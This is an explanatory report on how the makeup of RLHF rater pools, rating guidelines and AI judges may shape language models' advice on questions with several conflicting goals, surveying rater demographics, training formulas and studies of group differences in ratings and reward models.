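# How a Narrow Pool of Raters Affects Language Models' Advice on Questions with Several Goals

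## How preference data train a language model, and what advice with several goals requires

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build their chatbots on language models and train these models partly on people's judgments. A person reads two or more answers to the same question and marks the best one. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that people picked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who judge the answers are called raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers), and their recorded choices are called preference data.

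A language model has far fewer raters than users. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for later chatbots, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that about 40 contractors did the rating for it. If such a team shares an outlook, its tastes may shape the answers that every user gets. Suppose a student asks a chatbot which college to choose, and cares about cost, closeness to family and career prospects. No college is best on all three, and there is no agreed correct answer to check the advice against. Whether a narrow pool of raters makes the model worse at helping this student depends on what happens at each step between a rater's choice and the finished advice.

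### From base model to chatbot

Training starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. In doing so, it has learned a good deal about colleges. But if the student types in a question, the base model may well add five more questions, as if it were continuing a list on a web page.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example answers, and it learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, raters wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each prompt in another set, and a rater compares them. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

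OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons from one person. The company used about 33,000 prompts at this stage and, to save money, had only one rater judge most comparisons. The raters followed written instructions and had to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the raters could guess wrong, since they were not the users who sent the prompts and could not see the circumstances behind them.

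Developers use the preference data to train a reward model. They start with the fine-tuned model and replace its final layer, which picks words, with one that outputs a single number, the answer's score. Training raises the score for answers that raters preferred and lowers it for those they did not choose.

The primary model, the one that users talk to, is trained last. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and answers a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the primary model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step. The reward model replaces the raters from this point on, so its errors and blind spots become part of the training target.

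### How choices become scores, and scores become behavior

To get from choices to scores, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, r(x,A) is the score of answer A to that prompt, and ≻ means "is better than" in the rater's judgment. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability, where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores that make the raters' actual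 choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores count, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the probabilities.

The formula has no term for which rater made each choice. Training fits the same r to every rater's choices, and where raters disagree, the score reflects a kind of average related to what voting theorists call a Borda count. According to Lambert, this one score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and even the layout of the screen.

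The training of the primary model then has its own formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

π is the primary model, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. D is the collection of training prompts, and 𝔼 means the average over those prompts and the model's answers to them. The first half of the formula is therefore the average score, which training tries to raise. The second half is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the fine-tuned model from which training started. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that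 movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones it learned from, and without the penalty the primary model could end up giving one high-scoring answer every time.

The objective has an exact solution, and it bears directly on what becomes of minority views:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

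Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the student one of two answers, equally often. One recommends the college with the best career prospects, and the other recommends the college near home. The career answer scores one point higher because raters chose it 73% of the time. After preference training with β at 1, the model gives the career answer 73% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.5, it does so 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, the career answer outnumbers the other by about 22,000 to one, so the answer that raters chose 27% of the time almost never appears. Real training only approximates this solution, but a weak penalty still pushes the model from a majority among raters toward near-unanimity. The solution also multiplies each answer's starting probability, so an answer that the fine-tuned model almost never writes will stay rare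 unless its score is far above the rest.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the solution above to express the score in terms of the primary model's probabilities. It then trains that model directly on the preference data to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The raters' choices shape the result as they do in RLHF.

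### Who does the comparing today

Training has become much more extensive since InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's regularly updated textbook, describes the open recipe Tülu 3 as typical of a later stage. Tülu 3 uses about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Leading models in 2026 go through many more rounds, and some developers train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. Much of this extra training concerns mathematics and code, where a program can test whether an answer is right. Nobody can write such a test for the student's question, so developers fall back on preferences for questions like it.

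A fixed rule or another AI model can also judge the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO stage of OLMo 3, an open model with public training data, used 125,000 pairs in which a fixed rule decided the winner and another 125,000 in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did, with answers from a pool of 23 open models. The largest companies still use human raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and also describes post-training that aims at the values in a written constitution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes human preference data among the training material. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these judgments influence the finished models, because the makers of the most complex systems have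 not released full details of their training. Any effect of a narrow pool could therefore be smaller in current models than it was in 2022, or it could reach them indirectly, through AI judges that learned their standards from human raters.

### What the student needs

The college question calls for multifaceted advice, which is advice on a question where the asker has several goals that partly conflict. Suppose the student has two offers. A public university half an hour from home charges little, but few employers in the student's field recruit there. A private college across the country has excellent ties to those employers but would leave the student with heavy debt.

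A good adviser would notice all three goals, including one that the student mentions only in passing. She would then explain that cost and family both favor the public college, since the student could live at home, and that these two goals conflict with career. Finally, she would weigh the goals by the student's priorities, which only the student can supply. If the student has not stated them, the adviser can ask, or can make the recommendation conditional by suggesting the private college if career comes first and the debt is bearable, and the public one if a parent's health makes it important to stay close.

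Answers can go wrong at any of these points. One answer ranks the colleges by graduate salaries and never mentions family. Another lists pros and cons at equal length without helping the student choose. Raters who know nothing else about the student can spot both faults. They have more trouble judging whether an answer weighs the goals correctly, because they have only their own sense of what matters to go by.

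### Diversity of raters, criteria and answers

Writers on this subject use "diversity" to mean several properties of the training process, and increasing one does not necessarily increase the others.

The diversity of raters (their countries, incomes, ages, religions and family situations) is separate from the diversity of the criteria they apply, such as accuracy, tone, brevity or attention to the asker's family. A hundred raters from fifty countries may apply nearly the same criteria if they all work from one instruction sheet, and a single careful rater can score an answer on five criteria separately. Criteria can also change without a change of workforce, as they did for InstructGPT. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training but asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the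 final evaluations.

The diversity of candidate answers limits what raters can choose. If every candidate ignores the student's family, even a rater who cares deeply about family cannot reward an answer that covers it.

### Disagreement between people and conflict within one person

Two raters may disagree about the student's question because one thinks family should come first and the other thinks a career should. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The student's difficulty is different because she wants all three things herself, and she would face the same conflict even if everyone shared her values exactly.

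Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose separate tests for handling several goals and several people. A "multi-objective" test scores each goal separately, while a "jury" test models each person separately and then combines their verdicts by an explicit rule. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish suiting one user from representing a population, and warn that success at either is no evidence of success at the other. In their hypothetical example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that swaps these percentages still matches the overall 50–50 split but serves both groups badly.

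Raters may notice and reward the goals that they themselves care about, so a lack of variety among them could affect how a model handles one person's conflicting goals. Suppose most of the pool moved far from home for work and never regretted it. If they see an answer that compares the two colleges on cost and career alone, they may not feel that anything is missing. They may even prefer it to a longer answer that also considers the family. The reward model then learns that a paragraph on family adds nothing to the score or lowers it, and the primary model learns to leave the paragraph out. In a wider pool, some raters would have given the shorter answer a lower score for omitting the family.

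This hypothesis could be wrong for several reasons. Raters can notice that an answer ignores a goal they don't share, especially when the student has stated it. Good instructions could make raters check for every goal in the prompt. The base model was trained on many accounts of people who chose a college to stay near their parents, and preference training may not remove what it learned from them. A more varied pool of raters might not help either. If each rater rewards only her own favorite goal, the average of their choices may favor a one-sided answer, or one that mentions every goal without weighing them against each other. A clean test would change only the raters, keep the prompts, candidate answers, instructions and amount of data the same, and compare how well the resulting models advise people like the student.

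### Three kinds of pluralism

Research on models that serve people with differing values mostly uses terms that Sorensen and colleagues proposed. Overton pluralism means a model's answer covers the whole range of reasonable views on a question. Steerable pluralism means a model faithfully follows a perspective or value that someone specifies. Distributional pluralism means a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

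An Overton-pluralistic answer would give the student the reasonable case for each college. Sorensen and colleagues name advice-giving as a use for this kind of pluralism. Steerable pluralism matters once she says that family comes first, because the recommendation should then follow from that priority. Distributional pluralism is of little use to her. If 40% of the population would choose the nearby college, the model would recommend it to 40% of the students who ask, which doesn't help her work out which college is right for her.

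Wu and Bodhwani counted 18 efforts on distributional pluralism, 16 on steerable pluralism and only 4 on Overton pluralism among the 29 works that met their criteria. Even Overton pluralism doesn't fully meet the student's needs, because it concerns the views that different people hold. A model could report every group's opinion on where to study without telling her that the cheap college is also the one near her family.

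## Who the raters are

Most public information about raters is several years old. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described theirs in some detail between 2020 and 2022, before chatbots had a mass audience. Later developers copied many of the methods from those projects, but today's raters may be quite different people.

### Two early pools

OpenAI found the raters for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It kept the team to about 40 so that researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey from Ouyang and colleagues. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest were of seven other nationalities. The raters also wrote nearly 90% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, so the same small group influenced both stages of training.

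For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited workers in the United States, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each worker chatted with a model about anything she liked and, at every turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. A rater who asked about her own choice of college could therefore judge the advice by her own goals, which OpenAI's raters could not do with a stranger's prompt. But the dataset covers only the questions that these workers thought to ask.

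The table compares the two pools. Anthropic's demographic figures come secondhand from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers disclose about this kind of training.

| | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Helpful-and-harmless data (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors | About 20 people supplied some 80% of the data |
| Recruitment | Upwork and Scale AI | Mostly MTurk, some Upwork |
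| Location | Mostly the United States and Southeast Asia | United States |
| Gender | 50% male, 44% female, 6% nonbinary or other | Almost equal numbers of men and women |
| Age | 74% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or under |
| Education | 89% had a degree | Over 70% had a degree |
| Screening | Agreement with researchers, plus other tests | Spot checks of the workers' writing |
| Guidelines | Detailed | Loose |
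| Agreement with researchers | Soft cutoff of 75% for hiring | About 63%, measured afterwards |
| Source | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues; Chalkidis for gender, age and education |

The InstructGPT percentages are rough, since fewer than half the raters answered the survey and each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. Chalkidis gives 53% as the share who lived in Southeast Asia, but the survey question was about ethnicity.

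Other pools of the time had similar limits. DeepMind's raters for the chatbot Sparrow, presented in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and 81% were White. Google acknowledged in *LaMDA* (2022) that its workers included too many people aged 25 to 34, which it attributed to how it had recruited them. OpenAI surveyed 21 of its raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They had a range of nationalities, most commonly American, and were most often White.

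In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic compared one of its pools, 324 US workers who tried to provoke harmful answers, with the US population. About 79% of the workers were White, close to the 75.8% in the census, but 66% had a college degree, compared with 32.9% nationally. That gap could matter for the student, because graduates have already made the choice she faces. People who never went to college, or who left with debt and no degree, may take a different view of the expensive private college.

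### Pools with a wider reach

Volunteers built the dataset described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), part of an open project to make a chatbot. The project's organizers surveyed contributors on the chat platform Discord, and 270 answered. They varied widely in education, knowledge of AI and reasons for taking part, but a large majority identified as male. The organizers warned that the survey mainly reached people active on Discord at the time.

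PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, drew on people in 75 countries. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used its 8,100 prompts to study how training changes the opinions that models express. Many of the prompts asked only for facts, so the researchers filtered them and sampled 550 questions that call for a value judgment. Raters in even a very broad pool may therefore spend much of their time on questions where that breadth makes little difference. As of 2025, Chalkidis had not seen any leading developer adopt this kind of broader participation.

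### How a pool becomes narrow

Recruitment platforms and language requirements exclude many people before rating begins. Over 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. Bai and colleagues tried international MTurk workers and found their data considerably worse, though they relied on spot checks rather than a systematic study. They also chose which workers to keep by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, reasoning that people who write well tend to judge well. This favors fluent writers of English, regardless of their views on family or money.

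Pay affects who applies and who stays. Anthropic paid its red-team workers on MTurk between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which it estimated to be at least California's minimum wage, and paid those on Upwork $20 an hour. The work suits people who find those rates worthwhile and have the time. Paying per task also rewards speed. Bai and colleagues got data much faster from MTurk, but found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

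A few prolific workers can then outweigh everybody else. OpenAI used 56 contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that looks up answers on the web, and five of them provided about half the data. One way to measure this concentration is the effective number of raters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here s_i is the share of the data that came from rater i. If all 56 raters had contributed equally, N_eff would be 56. If the top five supplied 10% each and the other 51 split the remaining half evenly, N_eff would be about 18, and any further unevenness would lower it. For Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless pool, N_eff was at most 31, however many people took part. If 20 people made 80% of that dataset's roughly 160,000 comparisons, each made about 6,400 on average, and one person's dislike of long answers could affect 4% of the data.

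Screening narrows the pool further. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, developers commonly check how often raters agree with each other and with experts, then keep those who agree most with the experts. For *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), researchers admitted MTurk workers from five English-speaking countries and used one author's ratings of 17 examples as the correct answers. They dropped workers who differed from that author by more than one point or who often disagreed strongly with other workers.

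OpenAI tested people who applied to be raters for InstructGPT by measuring how often they agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. It also graded their replies to delicate prompts. Because the law did not allow it to hire by demographic group, it asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

Agreement tests screen out careless people, since someone who clicks at random will agree with a researcher on only about half of all pairs. They can also exclude careful people with different priorities. Suppose a test has 100 comparisons, 80 about plain quality and 20 about trade-offs like the student's, and the researchers put career first. An applicant who shares their priorities and agrees with them on 85% of both kinds scores 85. An equally careful applicant who puts family first might agree on 85% of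 the quality comparisons but only 30% of the trade-offs, and score 74. If the cutoff is 75, she would not get the job. Raters chosen this way could come from ten countries and still share their employer's idea of a good answer.

Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that screening did not make its raters much more alike. Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters from the same two vendors without screening them, and these raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters. If screening had made raters much more alike, we would expect the screened group to agree more often. Because both groups came from the same vendors, however, the result cannot show how either would compare with the general public.

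### Guidelines and personal background

Written guidelines can make raters of different backgrounds choose alike, and they can also cause faults that might look like the raters' own taste. InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, giving several possible answers to a simple question that had one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because their instructions told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Hiring more varied raters might have done little to fix this under the same instructions.

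OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations would have affected advice to the student too. Raters were to favor answers to the question the user meant to ask, and to mark down rambling answers and answers that assume context the user did not give. A rater who follows these rules might penalize an answer that brings up family when the student has not mentioned it, even if the rater cares about family. In borderline cases, raters were to choose the answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. Their personal backgrounds can then influence the choice, and weighing family against career is likely to produce many borderline cases.

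Anthropic gave its workers much more discretion than OpenAI did. It let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" mostly by intuition, hoping that a variety of views would make up for lighter checking. Their backgrounds therefore probably had more room to influence their choices. The workers' low agreement with Anthropic's researchers is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the two companies also used different workers, prompts and models. To separate the effect of background from the effect of instructions, a developer would have to vary the group of workers and the instructions separately.

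More detailed guidelines would not necessarily help raters judge answers to questions with several goals. Chalkidis found little published guidance for raters on conflicting objectives beyond broad rules about whether safety or helpfulness comes first. Those rules don't help a rater decide how much the student's debt should count in an answer.

### What developers disclose

Chalkidis surveyed public documents up to August 2025 on six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked ten questions about each family, including how the company hired and prepared its raters, and graded the information from 0 to 4. Detailed information was available only for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. OpenAI gave no further details about its raters for GPT-4 or the later models in the survey. Google wrote that it considered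 gender, age and ethnicity for some of its data work on Gemini, but did not make clear whether that included preference data. For Gemma and Qwen, Chalkidis found nothing on how the companies chose their raters.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites this survey to support its statement that developers of major models "virtually stopped reporting" on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Llama 2 is a partial exception. In 2023 Meta described several tests of its workers' language skills and judgment, but these may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Meta did not give the number of raters or their demographics.

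Chalkidis's main explanations are that developers now write mostly about reasoning and agents, that they may have little new to report about human feedback, and that models do more of the labeling. Companies may also want to protect a competitive advantage, but Chalkidis gives this less weight.

Academic researchers leave out much of the same information. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers frequently covered recruitment and the amount of labeling, but often omitted pay, training, language skills and demographics. Reporting in the papers improved between 2018 and 2025, while the big developers' reporting became less detailed.

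Anthropic wrote in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that several outside platforms hire and manage its workers, and it still used such workers in 2026. Since 2023, journalists have reported that companies outsource much of this labor to poorer countries. The pools have probably grown too, because Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, and a team the size of InstructGPT's would have had to make 35,000 each. Raters today may therefore come from more places than early raters did, with screening and guidelines still keeping their choices similar. The documents that Chalkidis surveyed don't contain enough information to check this.

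Xu and colleagues recommend that developers borrow from survey research by defining the population the model should serve, recruiting by quota through several channels, and recording each rater's background. Developers can then use these records to reweight raters' contributions. In Anthropic's red-team pool, for example, matching the census would mean counting each graduate's contribution about half as much and each non-graduate's about twice as much. But reweighting cannot supply the views of people who were never hired, and when a group is very small, it makes the result depend heavily on a few people.

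### When the rater is a model

Many comparisons no longer involve a person. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers, describes researchers turning from human raters to synthetic data and to language models as judges. Chalkidis reports that by the time of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, models generated most of the data that Meta and Alibaba used at this stage. That data includes example answers as well as judgments, so it is unclear how many comparisons a model decided. For the open model OLMo 3, no person picked the winner in any of the 250,000 pairs described earlier.

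A developer can show a judge model two answers and ask which one better fits a written principle. The developer can also skip the comparison by prompting a model to follow the principles and recording its answer as preferred to one that a model wrote without them. Anthropic calls its principle-based approach Constitutional AI, after the list of principles, or constitution, that guides the model.

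When one model does all the labeling, the "pool" no longer consists of people who compare answers. Even a million judgments from one model under one set of principles are more like the work of a single rater than that of a crowd. The people who influence those judgments do so earlier. They include the people who wrote the principles, the raters whose choices trained the judge model, and the people who wrote the text on which it was pretrained. Asking the model to apply several different principles adds criteria without adding anyone to the pool.

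Written principles have the advantage that outsiders can read a published list and object to it. Anthropic's early constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives. A principle could also require an answer to address every goal the user mentions, which might help the student more than changing the raters would. But principles, like guidelines, leave gaps. If a principle only requires the judge model to choose the more helpful answer, the model's own training determines whether an answer that stresses career beats one that stresses family.

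Developers can also widen the group that writes the principles. Chalkidis describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024), who trained one model on a constitution based on input from about 1,000 members of the public and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on many measures, but all the participants lived in the United States.

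## How raters' backgrounds affect their judgments and the models trained on them

Several of the rater pools that developers have described contain a much larger share of graduates or young adults than the general population. This affects a model only if people from other backgrounds would have judged its answers differently and their judgments would have changed what it learned. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They collected ratings from people of varied backgrounds, then trained models on the ratings of one group at a time.

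### How ratings differ between groups

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Each person read five answers written by a language model and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that each answer was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each one.

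People who read the same answer gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases. This figure overstates the conflict because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement. Three people choosing ratings at random would differ 96% of the time. Raters who found an answer emotionally aware also found it toxic 20.8% of the time and stereotyped 33.5% of the time. If they had been choosing a single best answer, they would have had to weigh these qualities against each other.

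Ali and colleagues then estimated the effect of each demographic trait while holding the others constant. They report differences in odds, which can look larger than the corresponding differences in probability. For example, men rated answers as "18% less toxic" than women did, which means their odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer is toxic, a man's chance is 45%. The last column of the table converts each significant difference in the same way.

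| Group | Compared with | Quality | Odds ratio | Chance of agreeing, if the comparison group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 61% |
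| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

The researchers tested 70 differences, but these seven are unlikely to be flukes, because all had p-values of about 0.01 or less and chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any quality. Ratings of helpfulness, the quality closest to good advice, did not vary significantly with gender, politics or ethnicity. The only clear difference in helpfulness ratings was that people in their fifties found the answers less helpful than young adults did.

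The choice of prompts and answers may have widened some of these gaps. All the prompts concerned gender and came from collections designed to expose harmful or biased answers. Wizard-Vicuna-7B, a small model without safety filtering, wrote every answer, sometimes under instructions to answer as a Republican voter or as a believer in patriarchy. Men and women might well disagree more about such answers than about a comparison of two colleges.

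People also differ in what they generally want from a model. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) analyzed a survey of PRISM participants, who scored the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity, safety and personalization. Average scores varied most by religion, location and ethnicity. Black participants, for instance, gave higher scores to creativity, diversity and personalization. This is closer to the student's problem, since a rater who values personalization might check more carefully whether the answer considered the student's family. But people's choices don't always match their stated priorities.

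### Models trained on one group's ratings

For the second step, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models with direct preference optimization. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and all were versions with weak or no safety restrictions. In each comparison, the two groups supplied equal numbers of ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as present (1) or absent (0).

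Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, or about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on the same measure than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

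Whether these shifts are large depends on the total effect of training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.242, so the gap between women's and men's ratings was a seventh of the total effect. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, and the political and ethnic gaps were more than half that size.

It's harder to say which models were better. Conservatives and Black participants had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps their generous ratings led to smaller changes in the models during training. Or GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, may rate emotional awareness more like white or liberal raters do, and so favor models trained on their ratings. The researchers compared its scores with those of two human experts on only 50 answers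 and found 85% agreement. They did not ask each group to judge the finished models, so a Black rater might have preferred the model trained on Black raters' judgments.

The sample of raters is another weakness. Only 138 Black participants took part, so each side of the ethnic comparison has at most 690 ratings. The results were consistent across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same people's ratings, so this consistency is only weak evidence that another 138 people would have produced the same gap.

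The differences between groups were not detectable in qualities outside the training. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings and models trained on men's did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). Training on judgments about one quality can still change another. When the researchers trained models only on toxicity ratings, using those from all raters, emotional awareness rose by 0.068, almost as much as when they trained for it directly.

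### What happens when developers discard disagreement

Ali and colleagues also tested five ways to handle raters who disagree about the toxicity of an answer. The table shows how much each method changed the trained models' toxicity; lower values are better.

| Method | Ratings left for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About three per answer | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | One per answer | −0.229 |
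| Majority vote | One per answer | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater's rating | One per answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | One for each unanimous answer | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But the methods also produced training sets of different sizes, which the paper does not report. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475. If raters were unanimous on about 15% of answers, as the overall disagreement rate suggests, the strictest method would leave only about 260, and lack of data alone could explain its poor result.

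Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both leave one rating per answer. Averaging did much better, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation. An average of "neutral", "agree" and "strongly agree" reflects all three opinions. Those ratings have no majority, however, and the researchers broke such ties at random when they used majority voting. With about three raters and five options, ties must have been common, which may be why majority voting did little better than picking one rater. The experiment is therefore good evidence that discarding ratings makes results worse, but weaker evidence about minorities, because it did not track whose ratings each method discarded.

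Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version dropped every neutral rating, so it also had less data. The comparison is still relevant to ordinary preference data, which often record only which response was preferred, not how strongly.

Another test combined two goals, reducing toxicity and increasing emotional awareness. Training on the toxicity data alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, but training on both sets of data lowered it by only 0.159. Emotional awareness rose by about the same amount with both goals (0.084) as when it was the only goal (0.083). When the researchers switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, training on the combined data lowered toxicity by just 0.020. Changing the training method affected toxicity about four times as much as choosing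 between women's and men's ratings.

### Audits of finished reward models

Outsiders can also audit reward models that other people have trained. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open ones, mostly in 2024. Elle took 493 questions from Pew Research surveys, had each reward model score every answer option, and converted the scores into percentages. A comparison with the percentages of people in a group who chose each option then gave an alignment score:

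$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{d(M_q, G_q)}{d_{\max}}\right)$$

Q is the set of questions, M_q and G_q are the model's and the group's percentages on question q, d is the distance between them, and d_max is the largest possible distance. A perfect match scores 1. Elle applied the same method to PRISM, where alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the reward model. Alignment scores depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group.

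The order of the groups was more stable. If one reward model matched a group relatively well, the rest usually did too. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means that every model put the groups in the same order. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

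This is surprising if reward models simply copy their raters, since most raters in the early pools were graduates. But some of these models had other sources, such as Starling, which learned from an AI model's judgments. The method may also favor groups whose opinions are evenly divided. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, its percentages will be nearly equal and will best match the most evenly divided group. Several models could then rank the groups alike without having learned anyone's opinions.

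Elle also tried putting a description of a person before each question to see whether the reward models would adjust. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without the description. If newer reward models behave the same way, adding to the prompt that the student comes from a low-income family might do little to make them score answers as she would.

Li and colleagues studied choices between answers, which are closer to what reward models learn from. They tested nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on pairs of answers that PRISM participants had scored, and counted how often each model gave the higher score to the answer the person preferred. For each attribute, they subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's. The table shows these gaps in percentage points.

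| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Employment | 1.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

The gaps for religion are probably inflated, because the difference between the highest and lowest rates tends to be larger when there are many groups and when some are so small that chance moves their rates. The rate for a group with 100 comparisons could easily be five points too high or too low. For one reward model, a ten-point gap between religions was not statistically significant. The evidence for location is stronger, with significant differences for eight of the nine models. But participants wrote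 their own prompts, so the people in one region may have asked questions on which it is easier to agree.

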